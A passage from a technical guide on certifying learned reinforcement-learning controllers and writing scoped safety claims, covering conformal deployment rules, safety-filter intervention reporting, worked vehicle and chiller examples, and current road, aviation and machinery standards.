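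For each set of conditions x, such as a level of sensor noise and a delay, the policy receives a score between 0 and 1. The score falls with the rate of violations, the severity of the worst outcomes and the time needed to recover. A score below h = 0.8 counts as a failure. Violations make up half of the penalty, so a policy with a violation rate of 20% could still pass if the other two terms stayed small. The search fits a statistical model to the scores so far and runs the next simulation where

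−|μ(x) − h| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

is largest. Here μ is the predicted score, σ its uncertainty and w a weight for how common the conditions are under the contract, while β and γ set the balance between the terms. The search therefore favours conditions that are near the boundary, poorly understood and likely to occur.

The decision then takes three steps:

1. A neural network, the certifier, turns a summary of the search results into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1.
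2. A correction q comes from 500 calibration policies. Each has a label y, which is 1 if the policy failed in more than 5% of fresh scenarios drawn from the contract and 0 otherwise. Its error is max(0, y − p̂), and q is the 451st smallest error.
3. The rule deploys the policy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05 and rejects it if p̂ > 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

The method applies conformal prediction to whole policies instead of single forecasts. Since p̂ cannot be negative, the rule can deploy a policy only if q is at most 0.05. An unsafe calibration policy has an error of 1 − p̂, which exceeds 0.05 when its predicted risk is below 0.95. Deployment is therefore possible only if no more than 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe with a predicted risk below 0.95. The certifier must either give nearly all unsafe policies a predicted risk of at least 0.95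 or work with a pool that contains few of them.

Jang and colleagues prove that

P(the rule deploys the policy and the policy is unsafe) ≤ 10%

If the rule deploys an unsafe policy, p̂ is at most 0.05 − q, so the error 1 − p̂ is at least 0.95 + q, which is larger than q. A new policy from the same pool has an error larger than q at most 10% of the time.

The theorem limits the share of all policies that are both deployed and unsafe to 10%. The headline "false-go rate" of 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method, is instead the share of deployed policies that turned out to be unsafe. Dividing the theorem's limit by the share of policies that the rule deploys gives the corresponding limit on the false-go rate. If the rule deploys half of the policies, up to 20% of those deployed could be unsafe, and if it deploys only a tenth, all of them could be. A rule that deploys every policy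 also satisfies the theorem if no more than 10% of the pool is unsafe.

The 4.4% is a good experimental result on two simulated plants, but the reported coverage of 88.6% does not make it a guaranteed rate, because coverage counts rejections as well as deployments. Even a correctly approved policy may fail in up to 5% of scenarios, or 500 of 10,000 episodes a year.

The theorem also requires the calibration policies and the new policy to be exchangeable, the calibration scenarios to be separate from the search, and the certifier to stay fixed. Jang and colleagues exclude the boundary-search runs from calibration because they over-represent rare conditions. When conditions departed from the contract by 10%, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%. At 30%, it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%.

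An operator who trains many policies and submits only the best breaks the exchangeability condition. Jang and colleagues list this "policy selection bias" among the possible violations. Their calibration policies came from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each, without selecting the best. Selection may help if it uses reliable evidence of safety, because the chosen policy may then be safer than average. It does harm if the operator selects by the certifier's own prediction. Suppose all 20 candidates for a difficult task are unsafe, and the certifier wrongly passes each with a probability of 10%, which the theorem permits. There is then an 88% chance that at least one passes and the operator deploys an unsafe policy.

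The operator could restore the guarantee by treating the whole contest as one unit and repeating it for every calibration policy, but this would mean training 10,000 policies instead of 500. Testing the winner directly takes far less computation. If it completes 59 new scenarios drawn at random from the contract without a failure, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5%. With 152 scenarios, the number of simulations that DEPLOY-RL used for its boundary search, the operator could accept up to two failures, and a policy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 80% of the time. This test needs no certifier or calibration policies, but it still depends on the simulator and on the contract matching the real plant.

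## Writing the safety claim

Most people who rely on a learned controller read only a sentence or two about its safety, rather than its proofs or test logs, so the designer should claim no more in those sentences than the evidence supports. The evidence differs from limit to limit, so the designer should write a separate claim for each one, starting from its row in the constraint register.

### A template for each limit

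The table lists what a claim needs and fills it in for the vehicle and the wall, using made-up test results.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Quantity, number and unit | Distance to the wall stays above 0 m |
| Class | Enforced, monitored or trained-in | Enforced |
| Mechanism | What acts on the plant, and whether any of it is learned | A filter with a fixed formula orders full braking; the brakes also apply if no command arrives for 0.1 s |
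| Assumptions and checks | Each assumption, with how someone checked it | Brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² (friction calculation; lowest of 100 stops was 4.6). Distance reading is within 1 m (surveyed markers). Vehicle starts at least 53 m away at 20 m/s (checked at start-up) |
| Operating conditions | Where the claim applies | Dry, level road; fixed wall; up to 20 m/s |
| Exposure | Independent trials, place and software version | 300 track approaches, one by each of 300 vehicles, policy version 7 |
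| Violations | Count and upper bound | None; at most 1% of approaches at 95% confidence |
| Interventions | How often the filter or fallback acted | Filter braked in 45 approaches (15%); no missing commands |
| Policy without its filter | Result, or "not tested" | 12 collisions in 300 simulated approaches |
| What voids the claim | Changes that break an assumption or outdate a test | Wet or sloping road, weaker brakes, a moving obstacle, any change to the filter |

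The 53 m consists of 50 m for stopping, 2 m for one control cycle and 1 m for the error in the distance reading.

The proof shows that the filter prevents every collision if the assumptions hold. The test alone supports a weaker claim, because a system with a collision rate of 1% could still complete 300 approaches without a collision. The test is worth reporting because it checks the assumptions and the software together.

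Retraining the policy affects only part of this claim. The filter does not depend on the policy, so the mechanism and its assumptions stay valid, but the counts of violations and interventions apply only to version 7. For a trained-in limit, retraining voids the whole claim, because the policy's measured behaviour was the only evidence.

A monitored limit also needs entries for the threshold and the measured delay between the alarm and an effective response. If nobody has checked an assumption, the table should list it as unchecked so that a reviewer can ask for the missing test. A reviewer could take a blank cell to mean that there was nothing to check.

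### Why interventions belong beside violations

Suppose two policies each complete 300 approaches without touching the wall. The filter had to brake in 3 approaches for the first policy and in 285 for the second. Their violation records are identical, but the second policy would have caused a collision almost every time without the filter.

The difference also affects the remaining risk. Suppose every intervention was necessary and the filter fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed because one of its assumptions does not hold. The first vehicle would then hit the wall about once in 100,000 approaches and the second about once in 1,050. A test of 300 approaches is far too short to detect this difference by counting collisions, but the intervention counts show it immediately.

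A system that achieves very little can also have a low violation rate. In the simulated household tests by Zhong and colleagues, one configuration picked its motions at random from those that the safety rules allowed. It collided in 7% of episodes, compared with 9% for a configuration that ranked motions with a learned model but had no safety rules. But the random configuration succeeded less often (31% of episodes, compared with 59%) and needed a person's help more often (29%, compared with 16%).

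Running a policy only behind its safety filter does not establish whether the policy is safe on its own. The log of rejected commands shows how often the policy issued an inadmissible command, but every correction moved the plant to a state that the policy might not have reached by itself. The log therefore cannot show whether the policy would have recovered or crashed without the filter. Finding out requires a test without the filter, which usually has to be run in a simulator, and any simulator use should be disclosed in the safety claim.

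*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares the same driving policy with and without a safety filter, which becomes stricter as the vehicle uses up a safety budget or traffic becomes denser. Across four simulated tasks, each under four levels of changing traffic, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, so the low rate comes from the filter and not from the policy.

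The averages still leave out information readers need. In the merging task, the filter reduced collisions by 89% on average, but only from 2.5% to 2.0% in the most changeable traffic. The tables also don't give the number of episodes, so readers can't calculate an upper bound from them. Tomashevskiy proves that the reward lost to filtering is at most proportional to the intervention rate, but does not report the measured rate.

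A single percentage may not describe interventions well. An intervention rate of 10% of steps could mean a brief correction every second or a fallback controller running the plant for one hour in ten. The claim should give the share of episodes with an intervention, the share of time under the fallback and the longest continuous period under it.

### One result in two wordings

The chiller trials show how a summary can be broader than the results behind it. In their introduction, Luo and colleagues report energy savings of 9–13% "while satisfying system constraints". In their results section, a chart of the limits on sensor readings covers only one of the two sites. According to its caption, the controller satisfied these limits "most of the time", at a rate comparable to the rule-based program's.

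The paper is open about the violations. It explains that some limits were too tight, so both controllers broke them, and that the team then corrected those limits with Trane. But someone who reads only the introduction would conclude that the controller met all 83 limits throughout. An accurate version still fits in one sentence:

"In three-month trials at two sites, the controller used 9% and 13% less energy than the rule-based program. By design, it kept its recommendations within all command limits. It met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the rule-based program did, though this was shown for only one site."

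The full claim would also need to include how large the violations were and how long they lasted, because the chart shows only an average for each limit over the trial. A reading that was 0.1 °F too high for an hour each day could produce a similar average to one that was 5 °F too high for two whole days.

The two controllers alternated daily, so the learned one ran each plant for only about 45 days of the three-month trial. Even 45 independent days without a violation would only show that violations occur on at most about 6% of days. The team also retrained the model daily and made software fixes during the trial, so the results come from several versions of the controller.

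Interventions could also affect the violation record. When a large violation made the system disable the learned controller, a rule-based program took over, so the rest of the violation may not have counted against the controller that caused it. Luo and colleagues do not report how often these handovers happened. To compare energy use fairly, they left out the two hours after each change of controller. A claim about limits should state whether it leaves out those hours, since a violation just after a change could result from the previous controller's decisions.

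### Three overclaims, rewritten

"Guaranteed safe" is too broad a claim for a filter that relies on a learned model, because the proof covers the model and not the plant. Suppose the filter adds 3 m to the stopping distance that a network predicts. The designer could write, "The filter prevents contact with the wall as long as the network underestimates the stopping distance by no more than 3 m. Its largest underestimate in 100 test stops on dry road was 2 m, and no bound on its error has been proven." Without a proven bound, the limit is monitored, and the claim should not include the word "guaranteed".

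Two recent papers state the limits of their guarantees clearly. Huriot and colleagues call theirs "soft" in the abstract. Zhong and colleagues guarantee only that every motion the robot carries out has passed a fixed set of checks. They list hazards this does not cover, including a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a payload that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. No motion that failed the checks could reach the robot, but their full system still collided in 3% of 600 simulated episodes, presumably because the checks did not capture everything in the simulated scene.

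"Zero violations" means little without saying how much the system was tested. In one of Huriot and colleagues' simulated tasks, a car had to drive past two obstacles to a goal, and their filter had no violations in 16 runs under the training conditions. A complete claim would also say what counted as a violation: "In 16 simulated runs averaging 605 steps, the car never entered a state that the network rated as unsafe. At 95% confidence, this could still happen in up to 17% of runs. The backup policy was in control for 3.7% of steps." The claim also has to name the test conditions, because when random disturbances changed the car's speed and steering, the car was in such states for an average of 2.4 steps per run.

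A simulation result is too narrow to support the claim that a system is "safe", however many episodes it covers. Tomashevskiy's main result could read: "In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the same policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The tests involved no real vehicle." Tomashevskiy warns that collision rates in simulation cannot replace validation on real systems. The theory applies only to the policy combined with the filter, and does not claim that the learned policy meets the limits by itself. The filter's guarantee assumes that an admissible command always exists and that the estimated safety cost of each command is accurate.

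### Safety cases

In many industries, regulators or customers expect a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment, with evidence for each step. The template supplies material for one, but a safety case must also include reasons why the listed limits are the right ones and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

NASA (2024) outlines how engineers can argue that a system with one learned component is safe. They first state what each component must do and what they assume about its surroundings, and show that these together imply the safety requirement. They then use an independence argument to identify the components that the requirement depends on. Finally, they show in detail that those components behave as specified.

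A safety filter makes the independence step easier. If every command must pass through the filter before it takes effect, the engineers can base the argument for the limit it enforces on the filter alone. But the argument fails if the policy and the filter share a part whose failure affects both. Suppose the vehicle's policy and filter read the same distance sensor, and the sensor reports that the wall is 20 m farther away than it is. The policy then brakes too late, and the filter does not correct it.

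### Current rules for road vehicles, aviation and machinery

For road vehicles, the main document on learned components is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It describes properties that manufacturers can use to support a claim of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is much narrower than a claim that the vehicle is safe. A full clause covers assurance arguments, including their context, the categories of evidence, and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. Other parts cover virtual and physical testing, periodic re-evaluation of the argument during operation, and re-validation and re-approval after retraining. These topics correspond closely to the template's rows on operating conditions, exposure and what voids the claim. The document is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard,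 and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

Aviation has more detailed proposals but no finished standard for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance. It also says that a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and that authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic. In June 2026, EASA published draft technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, and took comments until August. Its proposed rules from November 2025 cover only supervised and unsupervised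 learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

Applicants also need methods for meeting these objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods developers should use. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, should fill part of this gap. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' presentation of the draft, limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. The draft also excludes the two most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

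The draft standard's schedule has slipped from June 2026 to the end of December, according to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the working group responsible. The group plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) already goes beyond the draft's scope because it concerns a learned system at level A.

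Regulators also treat a fixed model differently from one that keeps learning. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, plans separate assurance methods for the two. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, within a defined range of operating conditions. A controller that retrains every night, like the one at the chiller plant, would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

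New EU machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The rules require an outside body to assess six categories of higher-risk machinery. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists one of these categories as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

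The regulation does not define "self-evolving". According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the wording covers AI-based safety systems. The inspection company Intertek (2025) considers it unclear whether the term includes a model that changed only during training. Until this is settled, how a manufacturer gets its product approved could depend on the template's entry on whether the mechanism contains a learned part. The category probably excludes a learned policy behind a conventional filter if the filter alone performs the safety function, but it may well include a learned filter, even one whose parameters never change after delivery.

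### A short claim backed by a table

Engineers sometimes object that claims scoped this fully become unreadable. The chiller plant's 83 limits would need 83 copies of the template, and a facility manager might learn less from them than from one confident sentence. A long list of conditions can also make it hard to find the one that matters.

The tables can be much shorter than that, because many limits share the same entries. One table could cover all 59 command limits at the chiller plant, which have the same mechanism and class. The 24 limits on readings could share another, with a separate line for each limit's violations.

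The reader can then start with a single line, as long as it is true when read alone. The chiller paper shows why the table is not enough, because the accurate wording was in a caption but the introduction gave a different impression. Zhong and colleagues do better in their abstract. They report that their full system succeeded in 3 percentage points more episodes than the version without safety rules, and say in the same sentence that the difference is not statistically significant. A table gives the numbers behind that statement, along with how often the safety rules rejected a motion and how often the fallback took over.

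A fact belongs in the safety claim if leaving it out could change the reader's decision. For the vehicle, the claim could be: "On a dry, level road at up to 20 m/s, the filter prevents contact with the wall as long as the brakes, distance sensor and starting distance meet the conditions in the table. In 300 test approaches, the filter had to brake in 45, and the vehicle never touched the wall." "Prevents" is justified because the filter enforces the limit. If the vehicle relied on a remote operator instead, the writer could claim only that it stopped before the wall in all 300 approaches, and would have to add how quickly the operator responded.
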